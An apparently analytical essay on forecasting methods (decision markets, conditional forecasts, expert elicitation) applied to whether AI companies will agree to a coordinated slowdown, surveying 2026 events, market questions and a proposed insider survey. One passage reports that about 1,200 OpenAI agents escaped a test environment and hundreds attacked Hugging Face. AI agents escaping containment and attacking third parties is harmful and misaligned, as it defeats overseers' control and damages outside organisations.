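If the director can use one forecast for many similar projects, she can remove the reward for predictability directly. Boeken and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the forecast and the share of projects in which the event happened, then subtracting the average gap that chance would produce.

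Suppose an expert forecasts that 10% of a certain kind of project will succeed. The director tries 20 of them and four succeed. The squared gap between the forecast and the 20% success rate is 0.01. The squared gap expected from chance alone is about 0.0084 (0.2 × 0.8 / 19), and subtracting this leaves a penalty of 0.0016. An honest forecast has an average penalty of zero whether the projects are easy or hard to predict, so the expert gains nothing by steering the director toward either kind.

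With this method, the decision maker doesn't have to choose at random or put a value on success, but she needs at least two results for each option she uses. A hospital that treats hundreds of similar patients could therefore use it, but a board that will hire only one chief executive couldn't.

### Do people actually manipulate decision markets?

Teschner and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment to isolate this problem. They recruited people online and showed each one two urns of 100 balls. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls, and the participants knew how many. They traded in a market for each urn, and a computer then drew a ball from one of them. Trades in the other urn's market were cancelled. The researchers excluded nearly half the recruits for failing a test on the rules, and showed the rest how much they could expect to earn in each market.

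In the first experiment, participants traded only with an automated market maker. Their prices were slightly less accurate when prices influenced the choice of urn and participants could gain by lying. When the computer always drew from the urn with the higher price, it chose the worse urn 21.8% of the time. In a version where it drew from both urns, so nobody could gain by lying, choosing the urn with the higher price would have picked the worse one 17.4% of the time.

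For some participants, a computer chose between the urns at random, but was more likely to choose the one with the higher price. This randomness should have discouraged lying, but the prices did not reflect participants' beliefs any more accurately, and the computer chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time. Less randomness would have led to fewer mistakes but given people less reason to be honest.

In the second experiment, participants traded in pairs, and the researchers found no manipulation. A trader who pushes down the price of the better urn now risks having a rival buy it cheaply and push the price back up. However, the experiment was small and provides only weak evidence that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The estimated effect on pricing errors was close to zero, but its margin of error included the effect the researchers had found among people trading alone.

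The experiments also provide little evidence about large stakes. Participants earned about $2.50 each and didn't care which urn the computer chose, whereas a developer who trades in a market on whether to hire him cares a great deal about the decision.

### Conditional pairs

The forecasting site Metaculus lets people forecast in conditional pairs. Each pair gives the probability of an event if some condition is met and the probability if it isn't. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance of a recession next year if the central bank raises its rate in December, and 8% if it doesn't. Once the bank decides, the site cancels the forecast whose condition wasn't met and later scores the other.

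Only one forecast in each pair is therefore scored, and when the condition is unlikely, the unscored forecast is usually the more interesting one. Suppose a site runs 100 pairs on conditions that each have a 5% chance, such as a coordinated slowdown by AI companies. Only about five of the forecasts that assume the condition is met will be scored, which is far too few to judge calibration. A forecaster could build an excellent record on the 95 or so scored forecasts that assume the condition is not met, while being very bad at predicting what would happen if it were.

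The scores also don't measure whether the difference between the two forecasts is accurate. If the bank raises its rate and a recession follows, nobody learns whether one would have happened without the rise. As in the disease example, the difference may not be the effect of the rate rise, because a bank usually raises its rate when the economy is growing quickly.

An evaluator can immediately check whether a person's forecasts are consistent. If she forecasts a 20% chance of a recession with a December rate rise, an 8% chance without one, and a 30% chance of the rise itself, her forecasts imply an overall 11.6% chance of a recession (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 8%). If she separately forecasts 10%, at least one of her numbers must be wrong. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, but this check works even when the condition is never met.

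Averaging can make a group's forecasts inconsistent even if each member's forecasts are consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives a rate rise a 10% chance and a recession a 90% chance if rates rise, while another gives 90% and 10%. Both therefore give a 9% chance to a rate rise followed by a recession. But if a site averages their answers to each question, it gets 50% for a rise and 50% for a recession after one, which implies a 25% chance of both. The site should instead average the two 9% forecasts and divide the result by the 50% chance of a rise, which gives a conditional probability of 18%.

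### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees to find useful questions about the distant future. A tree links an event that may be decades away to earlier events that would change people's forecasts of it. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers to these questions would change their forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

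Among questions that will be settled by 2030, the average question from the trees was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This is promising for choosing questions, but it isn't evidence that the conditional forecasts are accurate. Informativeness here is how much eight people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet.

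Hidden common causes are less of a problem for a tree than for a decision market, because a tree is meant to find warning signs, and a warning sign can be useful without causing the event. Smoke is good evidence of a fire, even though blowing it away won't put the fire out. Hidden common causes become a problem if someone treats a branch of the tree as a list of things to prevent.

Long branches also magnify errors. Suppose an outcome requires five steps, each with a 50% chance if the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 3%. A forecaster who gives each step 60% will put it at about 8%, two and a half times too high. Few forecasts of the fifth step will be tested, because the first four steps all happen only about 6% of the time.

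## A coordinated AI slowdown: what was asked and answered

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. Like the software manager, an employee of one of these companies who estimates the chance of a coordinated slowdown may be able to affect whether one happens.

In a coordinated slowdown, two or more leading developers or states agree to slow frontier AI development, which is work on the most capable systems. The slowdown is called a pause if some defined work stops.

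### From June to December 2026

In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a way to coordinate an AI slowdown. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek news report, the company argued that a credible slowdown would need an international agreement whose members could check on one another. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic's own pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same.

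In late July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the count soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary but did not call for a pause.

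The same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. A day later, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed to be "sort of paused", although there was no formal agreement to pause or slow down.

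In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, then setting common limits for companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

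Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump also rejected one because he feared losing ground to China.

Governments did take two smaller steps that month, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold talks about advanced AI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described a voluntary White House accord on companies' internal controls and outside auditors.

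In November, Pachocki proposed that the leading companies agree on a limit they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would measure progress by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't say what the first limit should be, and no binding deal existed, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, followed up Amodei's September essay. Most headlines, such as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), were about a delay at his own company. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier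 model for research aimed at making later ones more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Pauses by one company

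In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each independently paused or delayed some of their own work. Neither announced this as part of a deal with a rival. By the definition above, these were not coordinated slowdowns, however much they reduced the pace.

They may not have reduced it by much. UA.News notes that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. The company also released new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed before selling shares, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

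The public endorsements of 12 September are harder to classify, because four rivals said they wanted the same thing but none publicly promised the others anything. According to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*, a lawsuit in a federal court in northern California claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an unlawful agreement to slow down, mostly on that day. If the court accepts this, it will have found that the companies agreed to a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 and that their leaders did more than share an opinion.

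The law Amodei wants raises a similar difficulty. If Congress makes every company wait 90 days, they will all slow down together without having agreed to. A forecaster who cares about the pace of AI would count this as a slowdown, but one who cares about whether rivals can cooperate wouldn't.

### What forecasters were asked

In the oldest of these questions, two Metaculus users, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), asked whether certain companies would pause any of their models before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Metaculus resolved the question No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

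Metaculus followed in March 2024 with a better-known question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* It would resolve Yes if at least one of the three announced before 2026 that it was pausing "all training runs above a certain size" and gave safety as the reason. A pause of any length would count, so a single company could have made the question resolve Yes by announcing a pause of a few hours. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copied the question to Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

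Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* asked whether at least three labs would jointly commit before 2026 to constraining their AI's capabilities.

Two real-money markets cover pauses by individual companies. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* pays out if any of four companies pauses work on any model, "or any other AI research, for safety reasons". ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* recorded its price in June 2026. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price of the second market, which covers a much shorter period.

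| What had to happen | Where | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a safety pause of all training runs above some size | Metaculus | 4% (January 2025), 2.5% (June 2025), 0.1% (October 2025) | End of 2025 |
| The same event | Manifold | 12% at one point, 4% in February 2025 | End of 2025 |
| Three or more leading companies jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities | Metaculus | 10% (June 2025), 17.2% (September 2025) | End of 2025; resolved No |
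| OpenAI voluntarily pauses its research on capabilities | Manifold | 16% (February 2025) | End of 2026 |
| An international pause is in effect on 1 January 2028 | Manifold | 5% (February 2025) | 1 January 2028 |
| OpenAI announces that it is cooperating with a rival to reduce racing | Manifold | 62% (by May 2025) | "By 2027" |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI pauses any AI training or research for safety | Kalshi | 10% (3 June 2026), 13% (8 June 2026) | End of 2026 |
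| Anthropic pauses AI training | Polymarket | 40% (10 October 2026) | End of October 2026 |

The only three forecasts here that involve cooperation between companies or countries date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't reflect the July letter, the Hugging Face attack or Amodei's essays. The most recent prices are about single companies. In July, *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published in Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid AI progress, suggested that prediction market prices could be a sign of a slowdown. Before reading a price this way, it helps to check whether it refers to one company or several.

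In June 2025, forecasters gave a 10% probability to a joint commitment by three companies and 2.5% to a pause by just one of them. These forecasts are consistent because the three companies could sign a statement about limiting some dangerous capability without stopping a single training run, and signing is much easier than pausing training.

Fifteen people also forecast when someone would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. Their combined forecast was May 2030 if three companies committed before 2026 to constraining capabilities, and April 2028 if they didn't. Metaculus annulled the first forecast when the companies made no such commitment.

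All these numbers come from small groups. The two main Metaculus questions had 85 and 53 forecasters. Traders bet only about $27,000 on Kalshi's market in its first fourteen months, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, which keeps a copy of the market's page. In a market that small, one person with a few thousand dollars could move the price a lot.

In one exercise, the forecasting team at Metaculus and the policy team at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed partly in whether companies and countries cooperated or competed. Experts identified developments that would push the world towards each scenario, but they were not asked for a single probability of a slowdown.

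### How the wording decides the answer

On a literal reading, OpenAI's two-week pause in August is enough to settle Kalshi's market as Yes, but so is almost any other safety pause. Under the procedures Fortune describes, OpenAI's staff must immediately pause a training run if monitoring software raises an alert and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing one run for one evening under this rule would count. In practice, Kalshi relies on The New York Times to verify the outcome, so the market is partly a bet on what the newspaper considers worth reporting. A trader had already complained in January that the question was "so weird", because companies routinely pause development over safety concerns.

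Other wordings are much stricter. In Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a pause counts only if frontier companies agree not to advance capabilities and the pause lasts at least a month. A month without model releases doesn't count. On the same page, an international AI agreement must be legally binding and have at least three member countries, so a treaty between only the United States and China wouldn't count. Another Manifold question requires a company to take a concrete action and give safety as the main reason, but a delayed product release qualifies as a concrete action.

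The table applies four of these wordings to two events from 2026 and one that might happen. The answers are plain readings of the rules, not official decisions.

| Wording | OpenAI stops some training for two weeks | Anthropic delays a large training run by six weeks | Two rivals agree to stop advancing capabilities for a month, for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any company pauses any training or research for safety (Kalshi) | Yes | Probably | Yes |
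| A company announces a safety pause of all training runs above some size (Metaculus) | Doubtful | Arguably | Probably |
| A company takes a concrete step, mainly for safety (Manifold) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier companies agree not to advance capabilities for at least a month (Manifold) | No | No | Yes |

Someone who gives 95% under the first wording and 3% under the last may hold the same view of the industry. The Metaculus question had also closed eight months before OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, so the slowdown couldn't affect it.

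On 10 October, the Polymarket price implied a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, but readers could learn little from that headline. By 26 October, Anthropic had disclosed that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model, which it had planned to begin in November. It isn't obvious that delaying work that hasn't started counts as a pause. Two traders could therefore have agreed about everything Anthropic would do and still taken opposite sides of the bet.

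Altman's description of a slowdown would be especially hard to turn into a forecasting question. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he says progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Checking this would require knowing how fast OpenAI would have gone without the slowdown, and only OpenAI could estimate that.

### "We would slow if others did"

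Anthropic's June pledge was conditional, and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Tech Trenches is right that a conditional promise is very weak evidence of what will happen, but may be too cynical about Anthropic, which later delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals.

Suppose there are two companies, and each is 90% likely to slow down if the other does. If each has a 5% chance of slowing down when the other doesn't, the chance that both slow down is 30%. If that 5% is only 0.5%, the chance that both slow down is about 4%. In either case, both companies could sincerely say "we would slow if others did". That statement leaves out how willing each company is to move first, which largely determines the chance that both slow down.

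The July letter suggests that the companies are not very willing to slow down, since it says that each faces intense competitive pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same point. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each company would do best to keep going even if all the others slowed down, so a promise to join them would be worthless unless someone could enforce it. If each company would instead slow down once the others did, the companies would only need enough confidence in one another to start. A forecast of a slowdown that everyone believed could then help bring it about, just as a widely believed forecast of a run on a shaky bank can help cause one.

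Other public statements are even further from a probability. When Amodei writes that the industry must slow down, he is saying what it should do, and he could have written his September essay whether he thought the chance of a slowdown was 5% or 60%. The outside experts are also vague. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told reporters that the necessary coordination was "highly unrealistic", which one reader might take to mean 1% and another 15%.

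Amodei comes closest to a forecast when he rejects a complete halt. In a passage quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" suggests a low probability, but he doesn't say how low. The statement also can't serve as his forecast of a coordinated slowdown, which he supports, because it is about stopping or pausing development.

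None of these well-known statements includes a probability that a coordinated slowdown will happen. An insider may have given one in an interview, on a podcast or through an anonymous forecasting account, and only a systematic search could rule this out.

### Why insiders might withhold a number

There is good evidence that insiders face several kinds of pressure to be careful about what they say, but much less that any of these pressures explains why a particular person hasn't given a probability.

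Competition law is the best-documented pressure. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. The plaintiffs in the California case are already using public statements as evidence, including Amodei's essay, the replies to it, and the July letter's remark about competitive pressure. Lawyers may therefore have told executives to keep their forecasts to themselves, though this is only an inference. Such advice would be understandable, because if an executive said there was an 80% chance that her company and its rivals would slow down by June, the plaintiffs would want to know why she was so sure about her rivals.

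Competition law hasn't stopped everyone from speaking. The executives who replied to Amodei did so publicly within hours, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before dealing with safety.

Selling shares gives a company another reason to be careful about what it says, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. The prospectus listed the training delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. A chief executive's probability of a slowdown would therefore matter to investors. Even the Polymarket price, which came from anonymous traders, led 24/7 Wall St. to tell investors in AI infrastructure that 40% was too high to ignore.

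The timing fits the idea that Amodei waited until the shares were trading, but doesn't prove it. He had discussed an earlier delay on social media in October, so he wasn't completely silent in the weeks around the filing. The explanation is weaker for Altman, because OpenAI had said it wouldn't go public in 2026.

Employers and markets also restrict betting. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* that companies are hurrying to stop employees from using confidential information on prediction markets. Kalshi bans the staff of the four AI companies, and anyone else with inside information, from its pause market. The ban protects other traders and removes one motive for causing a pause, but it also means the price doesn't reflect bets by the people who know most. These rules don't stop employees from stating a probability. More than a thousand employees signed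 the July letter, and some added personal comments, so their employers evidently tolerate some public speech about a pause.

A few people may have no probability to give because they are still deciding. Amodei says he will extend Anthropic's delay if he isn't satisfied with its security by January. That is a decision rule, like that of the manager who is waiting for two test results. Levi and Spohn object to assigning probabilities to a choice one is still making, but their objection wouldn't stop Amodei from forecasting what Google or the Chinese government will do. Nor does it apply to the great majority of employees, who won't make the decision.

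In his second essay, Amodei gives a related reason for disliking probabilities. He says it was always wrong to think of building AI as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the risk. He is writing about the dangers of AI, so we can only infer that he feels the same about forecasts of a slowdown. But a probability doesn't have to be fixed, and he could revise his as people act, just as the student who studies the night before her exam can revise hers.

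Some insiders may worry about how people would interpret a probability they gave. If Altman gave a 70% chance of a coordinated slowdown this year, many people would take it as a promise, as they do when a central bank publishes its interest-rate path. If he said 5%, he would seem to have given up on something he had just endorsed. This explanation is plausible but rests entirely on inference, and it fits Amodei poorly, since he was willing to call a full pause infeasible.

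Stating a number could also weaken an insider's bargaining position. If American executives say they will very probably slow down anyway, Beijing has less reason to offer anything in return. If they say the chance is tiny, Chinese officials may decide the talks aren't serious. According to a headline in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China already calls the campaign a "Cold War tactic". To address this suspicion, Lifland would have the United States pause first to show it is serious, and then negotiate.

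The bargaining may matter less than it seems, because the United States could slow down without a deal and still keep much of its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow the American companies' work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. An insider who believes this should give a higher probability to an American slowdown than to one that includes China, and a question that doesn't separate the two will get a muddled answer.

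Others may not know what they would be forecasting. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, signed the July letter but wrote that he didn't know what form the tools for slowing down should take. "I don't know" may be his most honest answer until someone defines what would count as a slowdown.

### What silence hides

More than a thousand people signed the same sentence, but the comments published with the letter suggest that they don't broadly agree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms for pacing voluntarily, even before the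 government gets involved. The two could easily give very different probabilities for a coordinated slowdown, and readers couldn't tell that from the letter.

Without numbers, critics also have to guess what they are disagreeing with. Lifland writes that Amodei "appears to think" the right choices can make the risks very small without international coordination, but admits that Amodei never says so explicitly. Lifland thinks that very small risks would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei gave two probabilities, one for a slowdown with China and one for a slowdown without it, readers could at least see how much he is relying on each.

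Claims that something is inevitable or impossible are also harder to test when nobody gives a probability. At the end of July, Axios described a consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. Within three weeks, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. A short, partial pause doesn't refute the consensus, because its supporters can say that they meant something longer. But if they had given a probability that a leading company would stop some training for at least two weeks before October, the pause would have been some evidence about their judgment.

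Suppose one insider calls a coordinated slowdown practically impossible, meaning 2%, while another gives it a 40% chance. If it happens, the second insider will have given it twenty times the probability that the first did. If it doesn't, the result favors the first insider only slightly, by a ratio of 98 to 60. So people who say "impossible" and are right deserve less credit than they usually get, and those who are wrong can now claim they only meant "unlikely".

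## How to elicit insiders' estimates of a coordinated slowdown

A survey could ask insiders for the probabilities that their public statements leave out. The design proposed here borrows methods that researchers have tested on other topics, such as test questions, private estimates before and after a discussion, and payments for predicting other forecasters' answers. Researchers have not tested its questions about published figures and the respondent's own influence, or the full combination.

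### A question that an auditor can settle

Almost any safety pause would satisfy the loosest of the 2026 wordings, so the survey needs a stricter one. It could ask for the probability of an event that meets five conditions.

- Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all take part, under a public agreement with one another.
- None of them starts a pretraining run that uses more computation than any run it has completed, and each postpones at least one such run that was already on its schedule.
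- This lasts at least 60 days in a row.
- The 60 days begin before 1 January 2028.
- An outside auditor, who held the companies' schedules before they made the agreement and can inspect their computing records, confirms all of this by 1 June 2028. Otherwise the answer is No.

The schedules matter because a company that starts one record-breaking run a year will usually go 60 days without starting one anyway, so it could sign the agreement without changing its plans. If the companies refused to give an auditor their schedules, the organisers would have to accept weaker evidence, such as statements to investors.

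These conditions exclude several things that many people would call a slowdown, such as a law that forces all three companies to wait or a deal between Anthropic and OpenAI alone. They don't mention China. For each of these cases, the organisers can ask a companion question that changes only one condition, and the gap between the two answers shows how much that condition matters. A Yes also wouldn't prove that AI progress slowed much, because the companies could keep improving their models in other ways during the 60 days.

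The companies would have to settle many of the same details. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges. Lawfare adds that such detail could itself create antitrust problems. Without the government's permission, companies may therefore be most afraid to sign the slowdown agreement that is easiest to verify.

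### Two correct answers

Suppose each of the three companies has a 20% chance of joining if the published estimate of a slowdown is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise. Suppose also that they decide independently after seeing the estimate. The chance that all three join is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, after a low estimate and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, after a high one. A survey would therefore be right if it published either 0.8% or 72.9%.

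An insider could know all this and still be unable to express it in one number. If she thinks a low published estimate and a high one are equally likely, her honest private forecast is about 37%. But if the organisers publish 37%, the chance of a slowdown falls to 0.8%.

The organisers therefore need the response curve, and two points on it may not be enough. If they ask only what would happen after published estimates of 10% and 70%, they will hear 0.8% and 72.9%. A straight line between those answers wrongly suggests that a forecast of about 56% would also be self-consistent, when publishing 56% would lead to a 72.9% chance. Asking about 30%, 45% and 55% as well would reveal the jump in the curve. To avoid tiring respondents, the organisers could ask each one about two of the five figures and vary the pairs.

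Real companies would probably respond less abruptly, and they would also respond to one another. Insiders may be bad at guessing how a published number would affect their rivals.

### Six questions, in order

Each respondent answers alone and in this order.

1. What is the probability of the slowdown if this survey publishes nothing?
2. What is it if your own company publicly commits first? What is it if your company publicly refuses?
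3. What is it if the survey publishes an estimate of 10%? What if it publishes 70%?
4. If you did everything you reasonably could, how far could you raise the probability, and how far could you lower it?
5. How likely is each of the other companies to join? How likely is each if yours has already joined?
6. What will your colleagues' median answer to question 1 be?

The overall estimate comes first because a vivid story about her own company committing might otherwise pull it upwards.

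Suppose an engineer answers 12% to question 1. She puts the chance at 35% if her company commits first, 1% if it refuses and 6% if it does neither. She also gives her company a 25% chance of committing first and a 25% chance of refusing. Her answers are consistent, since 0.25 × 35% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 12%.

Her company is most likely to commit when it already expects the others to follow, so the 35% doesn't measure what a commitment would achieve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) deals with a similar problem by asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. The survey could likewise ask what would happen if her company committed tomorrow.

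In answer to question 3, she gives a slowdown a 9% chance if the published estimate is 10%, and a 30% chance if it is 70%. If her answers follow a straight line through those points, publishing her private estimate of 12% would make the chance 9.7%. Her self-consistent forecast is about 8.5%.

Question 4 separates people who are mostly predicting from people who are partly deciding. The engineer might say she could move the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. A chief executive might say he could take it anywhere from 0% to 45%, in which case his answer to question 1 depends heavily on a choice he hasn't made. The organisers should report his answers separately and ask what events would make him sign. They can then ask him how likely those events are, most of which he doesn't control.

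An insider's answers about rivals show whether she expects companies to move together. Suppose she gives each of the three companies a 25% chance of joining. If they decided independently, all three would join only 1.6% of the time. But she thinks the second company is 60% likely to join once hers has, and the third 80% likely once the first two have, so her probability that all three join is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 12%. Someone who agreed with her about each company separately could still give a much lower probability that all three join.

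### More than one way to reach a slowdown

Insiders can also break a slowdown into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. In this invented example, the first step is a trigger, which is an AI accident or a jump in capabilities that alarms governments. The second is permission, a written assurance that competition law won't be used against the agreement. The companies must then sign the agreement and comply with the five conditions.

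| Trigger | Permission | All three sign | They comply | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (30%) | Yes (50%) | 60% | 70% | 6.3% |
| Yes (30%) | No (50%) | 10% | 50% | 0.75% |
| No (70%) | Yes (15%) | 20% | 70% | 1.5% |
| No (70%) | No (85%) | 2% | 50% | 0.6% |

The total is about 9.1%. Someone who thinks only of the obvious story, in which an accident leads to permission, signatures and compliance, will estimate 6.3% and miss nearly a third of it. Paths without a trigger contribute about two percentage points. They include a slowdown that Washington arranges in calm conditions, perhaps as part of a deal with China.

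If these are the engineer's numbers, they conflict with the 12% she gave directly. There is no rule for deciding which to trust, so the organisers should show her both and let her change either.

The tree also reveals disagreements that don't show up in the total. Suppose a colleague puts the probability of a trigger at 60%, twice her estimate, and the probability that the companies sign after a trigger and permission at 30%, half her estimate. If he agrees with her about everything else, his total is 9.0%, almost the same as hers. But after an accident, her forecast would rise to 23.5% and his to only 13%.

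### Testing insiders on other events

The slowdown question resolves once, and one result can't establish whether anyone is calibrated. Even fifty results might not be enough. Suppose an insider gives a 10% chance to each of fifty unrelated slowdowns when the true chance is 5%. On average, two or three will happen instead of the five she expects. But a forecaster whose 10% was right would still see three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Asking 200 people about the same slowdown doesn't help, because there is still only one event.

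The organisers can instead test respondents on questions that resolve sooner. Roger Cooke's classical model is a formal way to do this. Experts give ranges for the questions of interest and for test questions from their field whose answers the organisers will be able to check. The model scores the experts on how informative their ranges are and how well the ranges match the truth.

Suppose an expert gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, but four of the true values fall outside. Her second score is low, because an expert with accurate ranges would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time. The model multiplies the two scores to set the weight of each expert's answers, and it can give the worst performers no weight.

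Many experts do badly on such tests. *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed those 33 studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Weighting experts by performance beat a simple average in 32 studies when Colson and Cooke tested it on the same questions they had used to set the weights, a comparison biased towards weighting. When they set the weights with 80% of the test questions and tested the result on the rest, weighting still did better in 26 studies.

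The weighted panels outperformed the simple average because they were about twice as informative, although their statistical accuracy was lower. Earlier researchers had also disagreed about whether the weights help on new questions. Because overconfidence is a serious worry in a slowdown survey, it seems wise to publish the simple average alongside the weighted one.

Suitable test questions for AI insiders would be about delays and releases, such as whether Anthropic will start its postponed pretraining run by the end of January, or whether OpenAI will announce another pause in training before April. Respondents should answer only questions about companies they don't work for, because an Anthropic employee may already know when the run will start, and a few employees could change the date.

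The test should include many unlikely events, because forecasters who can tell 60% from 80% may not be able to tell 2% from 10%. Suppose respondents give a 10% chance to each of 200 assorted events and only ten happen. The organisers could then treat a 10% answer about the slowdown as roughly 5%. This adjustment assumes that people who overestimate the chance of surprise delays also overestimate the chance of surprise agreements, which nobody has checked.

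Some answers will take a lot of work to verify, such as the day a training run began. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) points out that a proper scoring rule remains proper when each answer has only some chance of being checked. An auditor could therefore check a random sample.

### Two private estimates and a discussion

The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is a cheaper method that can run entirely by email. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it step by step in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts first study the questions and answer privately. For a probability, each gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess, because starting with the best guess would anchor the other two. A facilitator circulates everyone's answers under code names. The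 experts discuss why they differ, then answer again in private, and the organisers average the second answers.

The discussion is for sharing evidence and finding out whether people have read the question differently, not for reaching agreement. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave 0.5 or less, and the other estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

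That is a single, well-chosen example. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) provide broader evidence from forecasts of geopolitical events, where the protocol did well compared with a simple average and a prediction market.

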